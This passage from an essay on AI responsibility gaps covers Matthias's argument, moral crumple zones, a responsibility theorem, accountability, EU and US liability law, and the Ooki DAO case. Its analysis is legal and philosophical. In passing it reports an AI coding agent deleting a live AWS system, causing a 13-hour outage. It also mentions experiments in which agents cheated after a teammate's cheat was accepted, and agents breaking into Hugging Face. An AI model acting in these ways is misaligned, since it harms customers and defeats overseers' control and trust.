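One of his examples is a lift that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and a lot of money is lost. The lift's software learns where people are likely to want it. If a conference takes over one floor for a week, the software should start sending idle lifts there, and stop when the conference ends. It can only learn this by trial and error in the building, so some mistakes are unavoidable. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach a minimum, but it cannot predict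 what a particular lift will do on a particular morning.

Matthias describes programmers gradually losing control as programming methods change. A programmer who writes every line can find a faulty one. But a neural network stores what it has learned as numbers that nobody can read as rules. If it keeps learning in use, it may no longer behave as it did in testing.

Matthias does not count every blameless accident as a responsibility gap. He also imagines a technician steering a vehicle on Mars by radio, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm, nobody is at fault and society bears the cost. He worries that learning machines are adding a large class of cases in which people feel that someone ought to answer for the harm. Society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or find a way to deal with the gap.

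### The older problem of many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for any one of them. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Programming errors, poor testing, missing safety hardware and misplaced confidence in the software all contributed, and different people were involved in each.

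The discussion paper *Algorithmic governance and the diffusion of responsibility* (Heilbrunn, 2026) gives a more ordinary example, in which a company rejects a job applicant with the help of software. A data scientist designed the model, personnel staff selected the variables, a supplier provided the system, a recruiter interpreted the recommendation and a manager approved it. Each can explain one part of the process, but none can account for the whole decision.

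When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to divide responsibility among them. Matthias's problem is different because it would remain even if one person had done all the work. Someone who had built the hiring model, chosen its variables and rejected the applicant would plainly be responsible. But someone who had designed, built and installed the lift alone would still not have known that it would strand the executive, so Matthias would doubt that even this person was responsible.

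Thompson's answer was that officials remain personally responsible for what they contributed, however many others were involved. This seems right, but it does not give the applicant anyone who can answer for the whole decision. The employer, as an organisation, can answer for it because it chose to combine these people and this software. Heilbrunn wants companies to have identifiable people who can answer for such decisions, which would at least make it harder to pass an applicant from one department to the next.

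Two sellers with learning programs may face both problems. Neither foresaw the high price, and neither could have produced it alone.

### Four kinds of gap

"Responsible" can mean several things, and a case may lack one kind of responsibility and have plenty of another. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish the following:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
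|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | A partly automated car has an avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain her own conduct to others | A doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis because she relied on software she does not understand |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its decisions to citizens | A benefit agency relies on a contractor that cannot or will not say why its system made a mistake |
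| Active responsibility | People who accept a duty to prevent harm, and are able to fulfil it | A manager sincerely believes that her product's effect on privacy is not her concern |

Matthias's argument concerns the first of these. In his lift example, nobody may deserve blame, but the building's owner can still explain how the system works and ask the manufacturer to limit waiting times. At the benefit agency, an official may deserve blame for signing a bad contract, yet the claimant may still get no explanation.

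Responsibility gaps also have different causes. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci mention neural networks that are hard to interpret, trade secrecy, outsourced public work, and engineers who never learned to treat social harm as part of their job. They add that large bureaucracies produced such gaps long before machine learning. A tool that makes a network easier to interpret will therefore not help a claimant if the contractor keeps the explanation secret.

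Compensation should be added to their list as a separate item. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, describes a 2020 report for the European Commission on driverless vehicles that treats having no one to pay damages as a separate gap. A person can owe money without deserving blame, as when parents pay for a window their child broke.

### Moral crumple zones

When an automated system fails, people often blame whoever was nearest. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver, a human operator may absorb the blame for a failure and protect the technology and the company behind it. Elish's examples include Three Mile Island, where much of the blame fell on the operators although the control room had misled them.

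*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) applies the idea to a more recent failure at Amazon. In December 2025 the company's AI coding agent, Kiro, was assigned to fix a defect in AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending. Kiro deleted the live system to rebuild it, and customers in mainland China lost the service for 13 hours. Amazon attributed the outage to "user error" because the engineer involved had broader permissions than they should have had.

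Medsker and Virmani say that no human could have prevented this. That may be true of the engineer once the deletion had started, but it is too generous to Amazon. By their own account, the company required two people to approve changes made by human engineers but had never extended that rule to AI agents. Somebody could have extended it, so there were people responsible. The phrase "user error" is a problem because it directs attention to one engineer instead of the people who set the company's rules.

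A crumple zone is therefore a case of misplaced responsibility, though misplaced and missing responsibility can make each other worse. If the public wants a culprit and every designer and manager has an excuse, the person who clicked "approve" is convenient to blame. Before blaming her, one should find out whether she knew what the software was about to do, had time to consider it, and could have refused.

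### Did nobody have control or foresight?

Critics of Matthias mostly attack his second premise. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), for example, Johannes Himmelreich argues that a commander controls whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm because she is in command of it, even though she does not make its decisions. Danaher reports a similar suggestion by Sven Nyholm, who compares people in charge of autonomous machines with people who supervise other people. A head chef can be responsible for what the cooks send out even if she does not prepare every dish herself.

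This reply suits infrastructure well, since an operator can normally stop its software. Matthias partly anticipates it in a footnote, where he grants that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a learning lift without warning of its dangers, but calls this "a different point" from responsibility for what the lift then did. The two are hard to separate. Someone who leaves a loaded gun in a playground is to blame for leaving it there, and if a child fired it, most people would also blame her for the shooting.

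Königs (2022) illustrates the point with a simple case in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*. An engineer builds a self-driving vehicle and sends it out without trying to find out what could go wrong. She can no longer control it or predict in any detail what it will do, and it injures some bystanders. She did everything herself, so there is no question of how to divide responsibility among many people. She is clearly to blame, and the vehicle's unpredictability does not excuse her, because it was a reason to take more care.

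Königs concludes that a responsibility gap can arise only where nobody was careless or malicious. He then asks those who believe in gaps to identify conduct that is blameless only because the machine was autonomous, and that would deserve blame if an ordinary machine had caused the harm. Neither carelessness nor proper care qualifies, because carelessness deserves blame with either kind of machine and proper care never does. Königs says that nobody has clearly described such conduct, though he does not claim that none exists.

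Matthias would presumably answer that the engineer has the wrong kind of knowledge. He thinks statistical knowledge is no use for assigning responsibility, because it does not guarantee that a machine will avoid errors. But nobody has such a guarantee about anything. A driver who speeds through a village knows only that accidents are more likely at that speed, and this is enough to make her responsible if she hits someone. Matthias's argument works only if "knowledge" means the same thing in both premises. But the first premise is plausible if it means knowing that there is a serious risk of a certain kind, while the second requires something closer to predicting the particular event.

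Even so, Königs's question may have an answer. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller have compared AI with bridges, which sometimes collapse even though everybody took reasonable precautions, and society accepts this. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know what reasonable precautions are for a bridge, while for AI this is in dispute. In Vaid's experiments, for example, agents that rarely cheated alone nearly always cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Before anyone knew this, an operator that tested its agents only one at a time might have done everything a careful company thought necessary, but it would have much less of an excuse today.

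On this view, a gap in blame can open when a new kind of system comes into use, and should narrow as people learn how it fails. That is a smaller problem than the ever-widening gap Matthias predicted, but it still matters when companies replace their models every few months. The gap may also be larger for joint outcomes, which Königs's example of a lone engineer does not cover. Two sellers might each test their own pricing program carefully and still not discover what the programs will do together. But this excuse will not last either, because each seller can see its profits rising and ask why.

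Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a responsibility gap. According to Königs, Himmelreich requires that a human who had done what the machine did would have been responsible. This sensibly excludes the vehicle lost on Mars, but Königs objects that the answer depends on which human one imagines. A lift attendant would be to blame for forgetting about the 34th floor, but not for reasonably going where the crowds were. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept defective and proposes dividing it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

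### Would a gap matter?

Daniel Tigard denies that there is any gap, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. Danaher summarises the reasoning as a dilemma. If responsibility for what a machine did can be traced to some person, then nothing is missing. If it cannot, and the machine is not a fitting object of blame either, then nobody has any ground for demanding a culprit, and again nothing is missing. (Tigard also suggests that some kinds of responsibility might apply to some machines.)

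This argument is convincing about blame. People who lose their homes in an earthquake may be furious, but the lack of a culprit is not a gap in responsibility. The argument is less convincing about explanations and repair, because someone whose benefits a program has wrongly stopped can reasonably demand to know why, and to have the money back, whether or not anybody deserves blame. If no one can give her those things, she lacks something a decent agency would have provided.

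The usual worry about gaps in blame is that people who can regularly avoid blame for bad conduct will do less to prevent it, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue. Königs replies that carelessness is never excused, so careless people can still face blame, claims for damages and punishment. He adds that it may be fair to make people pay for damage they caused even if they do not deserve blame. His reply is sound in principle, but in practice a company that expects outsiders to believe there is a gap may take less care, because it has an excuse ready and usually holds most of the evidence about how careful it was.

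Danaher goes further than Königs and welcomes some responsibility gaps. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which every option violates a serious moral duty. For example, a doctor who can save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50, must fail the other. Danaher thinks people cope with such choices by persuading themselves that the choice was not really tragic, handing it to someone else, or making it and living with the result. Each response has drawbacks, and handing the choice to another person only moves the burden to them. A machine would not suffer from that burden, so delegating to machines may do less harm, provided people accept that nobody will bear full responsibility for the choice.

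Danaher claims this only for some cases, and says that some designs make the burden worse. The argument applies in part to power cuts. When a grid is short of electricity, operators have to disconnect some districts to keep the rest supplied. Letting software rotate the cuts may be kinder and fairer than making a controller choose which district loses power. But somebody must still write the rule, decide whether a district with a hospital is exempt, and explain these choices to the people who lost power. The software relieves the controller of a burden, but the public can still question the grid company. Most decisions about benefits, rents or fares are not tragic, and an agency that wrongly stops a payment has no comparable reason to want a responsibility gap.

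### The theorem of Tibebu and Shemtaga

Königs asked for a clear account of when responsibility gaps arise. In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) offer a mathematical one. They argue that in some systems nobody can legitimately assign all the responsibility for an outcome to individual people and programs. Their argument concerns people and AI agents that influence one another in a loop. In one example, a diagnostic program informs a program that recommends treatments, a physician reviews the recommendations, and the physician's updates go back to the diagnostic program.

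They treat responsibility for an outcome as something to divide into shares, and lay down four axioms:

- **Attributability.** An agent can have a share only if its action changed the probability of the outcome.
- **Foreseeability.** An agent's share cannot be larger than the probability it could have given to the outcome, knowing what it knew and doing what it did.
- **Non-vacuity.** At least one agent must have a share above some minimum.
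- **Completeness.** The shares must add up to 1.

Each AI agent has two scores between 0 and 1. Executive autonomy measures how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy measures how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply the two, so an agent that scores 0.9 on both gets 0.81. Let *L* be the lowest product among the AI agents in the loop, and *n* the number of people and AI agents in it. The proof then runs as follows:

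1. Take an outcome that only members of the loop can affect. By attributability, nobody outside the loop has a share.
2. To foresee the outcome, a member has to predict what the AI agents will do. A part of their behaviour, at least *L*, comes from choices and information that the others cannot see. Tibebu and Shemtaga infer that no member can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − *L*.
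3. By foreseeability, each share is then at most 1 − *L*, and all the shares together are at most *n*(1 − *L*).
4. By completeness the total must be 1, so *n*(1 − *L*) must be at least 1. This is the same as saying that *L* must not exceed 1 − 1/*n*.

Suppose the physician's loop has *n* = 3 and *L* = 0.8. Each member can have at most 0.2 of the responsibility, and the three together at most 0.6. The remaining 0.4 belongs to nobody. Here *L* is well above 0.67, the limit for a loop of three.

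The model lets programs hold shares of responsibility, so the total overstates how much responsibility is held by someone who can answer for it. Two of the three members are software, which can neither explain itself to the patient's family nor pay them. The physician is the only member who can answer for anything, and the physician's share is at most 0.2.

Tibebu and Shemtaga make this claim about only some automated systems. With the scores they chose for illustration, the hospital has an *L* of 0.175, far below the limit, and a group of trading agents has 0.621, just below it. A legislature whose staff check every AI draft but give the AI systems no feedback during the process has no loop, so the theorem does not apply, however autonomous the software is.

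Above the limit, an organisation would have to make its agents less autonomous, leave part of the responsibility unassigned, or stop tying responsibility to a person's influence and foresight. Tibebu and Shemtaga illustrate the last option with a designated overseer who had no effect on the outcome, which amounts to a moral crumple zone. In their view, better records and audits would help only if they also made the agents less autonomous.

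### Testing the theorem

The weakest step in the proof is from autonomy to foresight. Suppose the physician's loop can end in only two ways, harm or no harm. If only the members can affect whether there is harm, then only they can affect whether there is none, so with *L* = 0.8 the theorem implies that the physician cannot give either outcome a probability above 0.2. But the two probabilities must add up to 1, so the theorem as stated cannot be true in general.

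An outcome can be easy to predict even when the agent influencing it is not, and the mistake is to assume otherwise. A manager may be unable to guess any single price her software will set and still know that it overcharges customers nine times out of ten. The paper's appendix starts with a formula that includes a term for how common an outcome is, but the main result omits that term.

Assuming the limit on foresight instead of deriving it would repair the proof for outcomes that are hard to foresee. But the proof would then depend on the foreseeability axiom, which is much too strict. Suppose a driver who runs a red light has a one in fifty chance of hitting someone. If she does, the axiom limits her share of responsibility to at most 0.02. This example involves no AI and no loop, and nearly everyone would hold her fully responsible. She needs some foresight of the danger to deserve blame,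 but the amount of blame does not shrink in proportion to the odds.

Tibebu and Shemtaga support the axiom with a legal doctrine under which damages depend on the probability that the defendant caused the harm. But a court estimates that probability afterwards from the evidence, while the axiom uses the probability of harm that the defendant could have predicted beforehand. Other parts of the law contradict the axiom. Strict liability makes some people pay for harm even when they were not at fault, and vicarious liability makes an employer answer for wrongs that employees commit in their work, even if the employer could not have foreseen them.

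Courts also do not always treat responsibility as a fixed total divided into shares that add up to 1. Under joint and several liability, a victim can recover the whole loss from any one of several wrongdoers. Tibebu and Shemtaga rightly cite this rule as evidence that courts do not accept partial allocation, but it also shows that one wrongdoer's responsibility need not reduce another's. If two people push a car off a cliff together, each can be fully responsible for the wreck.

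Treating responsibility as a cake implies that, in the example with *L* = 0.8, the hospital could remove the shortfall by passing the messages through two more clerks who had some slight influence on the outcome, since five members at 0.2 each make 1. This is odd because adding people in this way usually makes it harder to find anyone responsible, which was Thompson's complaint.

Another difficulty is that the theorem covers only outcomes that nobody outside the loop can affect, which excludes the designer who wrote the treatment program and the hospital manager who could have switched it off. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that every such loop produces an outcome of this kind, because an outsider's action does not change the rules the members follow. But an outsider can change the information the members receive, and a designer or operator can change the rules themselves. In most real infrastructure,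 someone outside the loop has this power. It is hard to think of a harm from AWS's software, for instance, that AWS could not have made more or less likely.

Once those people are included, the proof no longer shows that the shares must fall short of 1. They still could, since the designer's foresight may also be poor.

The scores would also be hard to obtain. Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest estimating executive autonomy from records of which actions supervisors approved, and epistemic autonomy by comparing the agent's predictions with the supervisors'. The first seems feasible where supervisors review a fair sample of actions. The second requires measuring how much information a person's beliefs share with a program's, and it is not obvious what should count as a language model's beliefs. Small errors would matter. In the trading example, raising both scores by 0.03 would move the system across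 the limit. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested their formulas on 3,000 randomly generated systems, but they say this checks only whether the model is consistent, not whether it describes real systems.

These objections seem strong. If they hold, the theorem shows that four demands can conflict when foresight is poor, so that at least one must be relaxed, but not that autonomous agents make responsibility disappear. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept much of this. They note that the impossibility no longer holds if a group can be responsible as a whole, as in Ubuntu and Confucian ethics, and they suggest avoiding it by assigning responsibility to coalitions of agents.

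A simpler solution is to stop requiring one kind of responsibility to meet all four demands. It makes sense to blame people only for harm they could have foreseen, but their shares of blame need not add up to a fixed total. Compensation need not depend on foresight, though it makes sense for it to be complete, because a victim who receives 60 percent of her losses is still out of pocket. If the physician's loop injured a patient and everyone involved had been careful, the hospital could owe her the full amount even though nobody deserved blame.

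## Accountability and liability

A patient injured by a physician and two programs may want an explanation as well as money. Accountability concerns the duty to explain and liability concerns the duty to pay, and an organisation can have one duty without the other.

### What accountability requires

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which might be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a manager. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

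The consequences need not be formal penalties. In many countries an ombudsman cannot fine anybody, but a critical report can lead parliament to put pressure on a minister. Bovens insists that some consequence must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information. Cranefield and Oren describe a harsher system in ancient Athens, where elected officials had to justify themselves to a public assembly ten times a year and could face trial, exile or death if they lost its confidence.

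By this standard, AWS was only weakly accountable for its October outage. Its customers could leave, but it explained itself largely at its own discretion.

People often use "accountability" to mean responsibility, transparency or liability, though the four differ. Suppose a grid company's software disconnects a street for a day, and the food in a café's freezers spoils. If an engineer knew about a fault in the software and ignored it, she is responsible, even if nobody finds out and the law gives the café's owner no claim. If the company publishes its code and a record of every disconnection, it is transparent, though there may be nobody with the authority to question it about them.

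A statute might require the company to pay a fixed sum for any cut longer than twelve hours. The company would then be liable even if the software was right to disconnect the street, and it could pay without giving an explanation. Alternatively, a regulator with the power to impose fines might question the managers in private and conclude that they had acted properly and owed nothing. The managers would still have been held accountable, even though the public learned nothing.

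A forum also has to decide whom to question. Bovens describes four options for decisions that many people contributed to: the organisation itself, the person at the top, every member, or each person for their own contribution. Judging each person separately is the fairest basis for punishment, but outsiders must first find out who did what. Questioning the organisation avoids this difficulty, so the organisation is usually the best place to start when a decision was automated.

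The organisation can still divide the work internally. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, developers decide who oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that it is adequate. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how developers should interpret these four roles.

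### Supply chains of models and services

Questioning one organisation works less well when several produced the decision. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) study systems that different organisations build, run and use, with data passing between them. One example is exam-monitoring software that repackages Amazon's facial recognition service and is sold to universities.

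Suppose exam-monitoring software fails to recognise a student's face and reports her for possible cheating. Several organisations are involved, and each controls only part of the process. The university chose the software and decides what to do about the report. The monitoring company wrote the rule that triggers a report. Amazon trained the recognition model, runs it on its own computers and can change it. Other firms may have labelled the photographs used in training.

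They may also know little about one another. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what each can see (Tibebu and Shemtaga's paper uses the phrase differently). A company usually knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps the firms those deal with, but not much beyond that. Amazon may not know that its service is monitoring exams, and the university may not know that Amazon is involved. Assessing the risk properly requires knowing both how the model was made and how people use it, and often nobody knows both. The chain can also change from one request to the next, as when a camera service sends only some of its pictures to a second service for identification.

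Power in these chains is also uneven. A cloud provider with millions of customers needs each of them much less than they need the provider, so it can offer take-it-or-leave-it contracts, disclaim liability and withdraw services. European data protection law distinguishes a "controller", which decides how and why to use personal data and has most of the duties, from a "processor", which follows the controller's instructions. According to Cobbe and colleagues, AI providers try to present themselves as processors even where they use customers' data for their own purposes. The EU's Court of Justice looks at who really has influence, whatever the contract says, but only if someone brings a case.

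One response is to make the university answer for the whole chain. The student would then know where to complain, and the university could withdraw the accusation without waiting to learn whose component had failed. It would also have a reason to choose its suppliers carefully. But it could not retrain Amazon's model, and it might not be able to explain the error.

The arrangement could even protect the wrong company. Cobbe and colleagues warned that an early draft of the EU's AI Act would have made some customers responsible for training and testing that they had no part in. The customers could not have complied, though they could have pretended to, and the developer would have had no obligations. (The final Act puts some duties directly on developers of general-purpose models.)

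*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests allocating responsibility according to what each company contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. These are sensible criteria for dividing the cost among the companies, but a student should not have to work out the division before she can complain. It would be better for her to deal with one organisation, which would have a right to information and repayment from its suppliers. It is hard to say how often an operator would be unable to handle this role, because researchers have documented relatively few of the relationships between these companies (*Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, 2026).

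### Three liability regimes

In *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct*, Beckers and Teubner (2023) argue against a single liability rule for all algorithms. They say it would be unfair to make the operator pay for everything where programmers, producers or a whole industry created the risk. They also reject separate rules for each type of machine, because politicians would regulate whatever was in the news. They ask why the car industry should face strict liability while hospital patients remain unprotected from algorithmic errors.

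They propose three regimes instead. Enterprise liability applies only if principal-agent liability does not, and the fund pays only if neither does.

| Regime | When it applies | Who pays | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal-agent liability | Someone delegates a task to a program that makes its own decisions, and the program breaches a duty | The user of the program | An investment program loses a client's money |
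| Enterprise liability | People and software work together so closely that nobody can attribute an unlawful decision to either | Usually the software's producer first, which can recover shares from the others | Journalists and software wrongly accuse someone |
| Industry fund | Connected programs cause damage together and breach a duty | A fund financed by the industry | The Flash Crash |

**Robo-advice.** The Hong Kong businessman Samathur Li lost over $20 million on 14 February 2018 while a computer system called K1 was trading for him. K1 predicted the prices of American stock futures from signs of investors' mood in online sources. The loss came from a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell once a price falls to a set level. Li sought $23 million from Raffaele Costa, the investment broker who provided the system.

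Beckers and Teubner argue that if Costa had fulfilled all his own duties, Li would recover nothing under current law, because nobody is liable for a machine failure alone. Under their rule, Costa had a duty to manage Li's portfolio competently and delegated it to K1, so he would be liable for K1's breaches as if a human assistant had committed them. Li could recover his losses even if they were purely financial.

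The comparison with an assistant is a good one, since a firm should not escape a duty by giving the work to software. But losing money is not in itself a breach of duty, and human managers regularly lose their clients' money. A court would have to decide what a competent manager would have done in K1's place. Beckers and Teubner call the stop-loss order unlawful but do not explain why. Their version also differs from the real dispute, in which Li's main complaint was that Costa had exaggerated what K1 could do. Courts can judge that like any other sales claim.

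This regime also makes the user alone liable, which is reasonable for a broker but harsh for a consumer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves the customer to bear the losses an AI agent causes. Someone who lets an agent make her payments has also delegated a task to software, and if a court treated her as the principal, she could owe others money for the mistakes of a program she cannot inspect. Beckers and Teubner would keep product liability alongside their rule, but product liability generally does not cover purely financial losses, so the developer might pay nothing.

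**Document analysis.** Beckers and Teubner base a partly invented case on the Panama Papers, a leak of records about offshore companies that an international group of reporters sorted with the help of software. In their version, the investigation accuses someone who did nothing wrong, although the software worked as intended and the journalists checked its results carefully. They would treat the journalists and the software as one association that committed the wrong. The victim could sue the company at the centre of the network, which might be the news organisation or the software's producer. That company could then recover money from the other participants according to how far each benefited from the work and controlled it. For example, if the victim sued the producer, and the producer's share of €100,000 in damages was 30 percent, it would first pay the whole sum and then try to recover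 €70,000 from the others.

Journalism is an odd example, because a newspaper is already responsible for what it prints, however it sorted the documents. To protect reporting, American defamation law generally shields careful publishers from liability, but enterprise liability would remove that protection from any newsroom that used software. The producer of a general search tool could also have to pay damages for articles it had never seen.

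The regime suits the hospital case better. There, it may be impossible to tell whether the injured patient's treatment went wrong in the diagnosis, the recommendation or the physician's review. She would only have to prove that the joint decision was unlawful and harmed her. The participants would also have a reason to keep good records, since any of them could avoid paying by showing that the error arose elsewhere.

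In cases like the Flash Crash, where connected trading programs amplified each other's actions, Beckers and Teubner consider it futile to search for one responsible trader. They propose that the financial regulator run a fund modelled on the American Superfund for cleaning up pollution. Producers and users of trading programs would pay a small fee for market access, in proportion to their market share. The regulator could also order changes to the trading system, such as slowing the programs down.

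A fund can compensate people without first establishing who was at fault, but it weakens each firm's incentive to be careful. Suppose fifty firms contribute equally to the fund, and one of them could spend $1 million on a safeguard that would reduce expected claims by $5 million. The firm's own contributions would fall by only $100,000, so it would lose money by installing the safeguard.

The regulator's power to order changes would help with this. But after a crash, Beckers and Teubner would assign repairs to the firms best able to make them, which could discourage firms from developing that ability. Charging riskier firms more, as many deposit-insurance schemes do with banks, would further improve the incentives, but the charges would be hard to set for programs that are dangerous only in combination.

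The fund would also pay only if the connected programs had broken a law or breached some other duty. Beckers and Teubner add this condition to exclude ordinary market losses. But they present the Flash Crash as a case in which each algorithm acts correctly by itself, so it is unclear what duty the algorithms would have breached. The fund might therefore refuse to pay in the cases it was meant for.

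After the 2010 crash, the exchanges cancelled trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from those before it. This cruder remedy returned the shares and the money without deciding who was at fault. Investors who had sold at 50 percent below the pre-crash price got nothing back.

### The law in Europe and the United States

European legislators have taken a different approach and extended the existing rules on defective products to software. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, covers products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive.

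Manufacturers must pay for harm caused by their defective products even if they were not careless. The new directive counts software as a product, and its recitals, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

Suppose an update to the software in a home battery makes it overheat, and the fire destroys a family's house. The family must prove that the battery was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. Since the manufacturer has most of the evidence, the directive helps them in several ways:

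- Once the family have shown that their claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and to present it in an understandable form. Courts must limit disclosure to what is necessary and can protect trade secrets.
- If the manufacturer does not disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the battery was defective. It also presumes this after an obvious malfunction in normal use, or if the battery broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent such damage.
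- If technical complexity still makes the proof excessively difficult, the family need only show that a defect, or its link to the fire, is likely. The court then presumes it.

The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. It cannot defend itself by showing that the battery was safe when it left the factory, because it controlled the update. If another company supplied the faulty software as a component, that company is liable too, and the family can claim the full amount from either. This deals with much of the supply-chain problem, because the companies have to divide the compensation between themselves, and neither can use a contract to exclude its liability to the family.

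Under the directive, a court deciding whether a product is defective must also consider its ability to keep learning and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. But a manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless national law removes this defence. The defence leaves something like Matthias's responsibility gap, but a narrower one, because a manufacturer cannot rely on its own ignorance if others knew how to find the defect.

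A more serious limit is that the directive covers only some kinds of harm. People can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. They cannot claim for purely financial loss, and companies cannot claim for their own losses at all. The directive would not have helped Moffatt with his air fare, Li with his investments, or the shops that lost sales during the AWS outage. It would normally not help a claimant whose benefits stopped by mistake either. The harm done by markets and benefit systems is mostly financial, so other law has to deal with it.

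Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament. The national laws matter because people generally cannot enforce an EU directive directly against a private company.

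A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have reached some of the remaining cases. It would still have required fault but made it easier to prove, through disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, a presumption that the defendant's fault had led to the system's harmful output. It would have applied to any type of damage that national law compensates, including financial loss in some countries.

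The European Commission withdrew this proposal in 2025, and the European Parliament was still arguing about it in October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members want new liability rules, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari said that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. Kokalari's argument overlooks compensation, because the AI Act sets duties and fines but does not give injured people a right to damages. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. That example doesn't help her case much, because the revised Product Liability Directive already covers explosions, and the gap concerns purely financial harm.

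The United States has no general federal law on liability for AI, so most cases depend on state law. Since January 2026, a California statute, Assembly Bill 316, has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Claimants must still establish a ground for liability, and defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, could not have foreseen it, or share the fault with someone else. Stanciuc reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested going further after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. His idea would cover companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

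### Should software be a legal person?

A legal person is anything that can have its own legal rights and duties. Companies are legal persons, so they can own property, make contracts and appear in court. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a similar status, "electronic persons", for the most sophisticated robots. More than 150 experts in AI, law and other fields signed an open letter against the idea, and the Commission did not adopt it.

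Beckers and Teubner also oppose full personhood for today's algorithms, since a program with no interests or money of its own has no use for it. But they want a limited form of it for delegated assistants like K1 because, they argue, a broker can be liable for an assistant's breach of duty only if the assistant is legally capable of committing one. They think courts could recognise this capacity without waiting for legislation, as courts have done with some associations of people.

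The law can solve the same problem more simply. Most American states have long had statutes that let programs form contracts for their users, even if nobody reviewed the deal, without making the programs legal persons. The tribunal in Moffatt's case likewise held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot by treating the chatbot as part of the website. A court could do the same with K1 by ruling that a broker's duty to provide competent management still applies when software does the work.

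A better argument for personhood is that an AI agent with its own legally separate funds would give victims a definite defendant and something to claim from, even after the operator had gone out of business. Maritime law offers a loose precedent. In some countries a claimant can sue a ship, even though it can't understand the proceedings, and the court can seize the ship and sell it to pay the debt.

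The ship, however, is valuable, and the court can seize it. An operator could set up a software "person" with $10,000, let it take risks worth millions, and keep the profits. If the software then caused a loss of $1 million, the victims would get one cent for every dollar they lost. Legislators could require the software to have insurance or a minimum amount of capital, but they can require the same of operators without creating a new legal person, just as most countries require car owners to have insurance.

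Giving software legal personhood could also make accountability worse. The software might own a bank account but have no employees to answer a regulator's questions. Its operator would have an excuse to send complainants to the software.

### The Ooki DAO and Tornado Cash cases

These objections assume that there is an operator to hold liable instead. Two American cases involving smart contracts test that assumption. Smart contracts are programs that run automatically when someone sends them a request. They are stored on a blockchain, a shared record kept by many computers.

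Ooki DAO was a decentralised autonomous organisation, a group whose members made decisions by voting with digital tokens. It ran software that let people trade digital assets with borrowed money. The company bZeroX built the software, then transferred control of it to the token holders in 2021. According to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), one of the founders had told members that regulators could not make them comply after the transfer.

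The CFTC sued Ooki DAO in September 2022, alleging illegal trading and a failure to check customers' identities. The DAO had no office or director to receive the court papers, so the agency sent them through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted a notice in its online forum. Judge William Orrick accepted this, partly because members had discussed the lawsuit in the forum and so evidently knew about it. After industry groups objected, he had the agency serve the two founders too, as token holders. In December he confirmed that the CFTC could sue the DAO as an unincorporated association, a group of people acting together without forming a company.

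Nobody appeared in court to defend Ooki DAO. In June 2023 the court ordered it to pay $643,542 and close its website, and banned it from trading. In Bovens's terms, the court passed judgement and imposed consequences, but there was almost no account, because the DAO never explained its conduct.

The court had found people who governed the code by voting, so it did not need to treat any code as a person. It was harder to decide which people counted as members. The CFTC counted those who had voted with their tokens. Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented, partly because she thought this would discourage people from taking part in governance. Her objection is fair, although people who vote on how to run a trading service do have some control over it.

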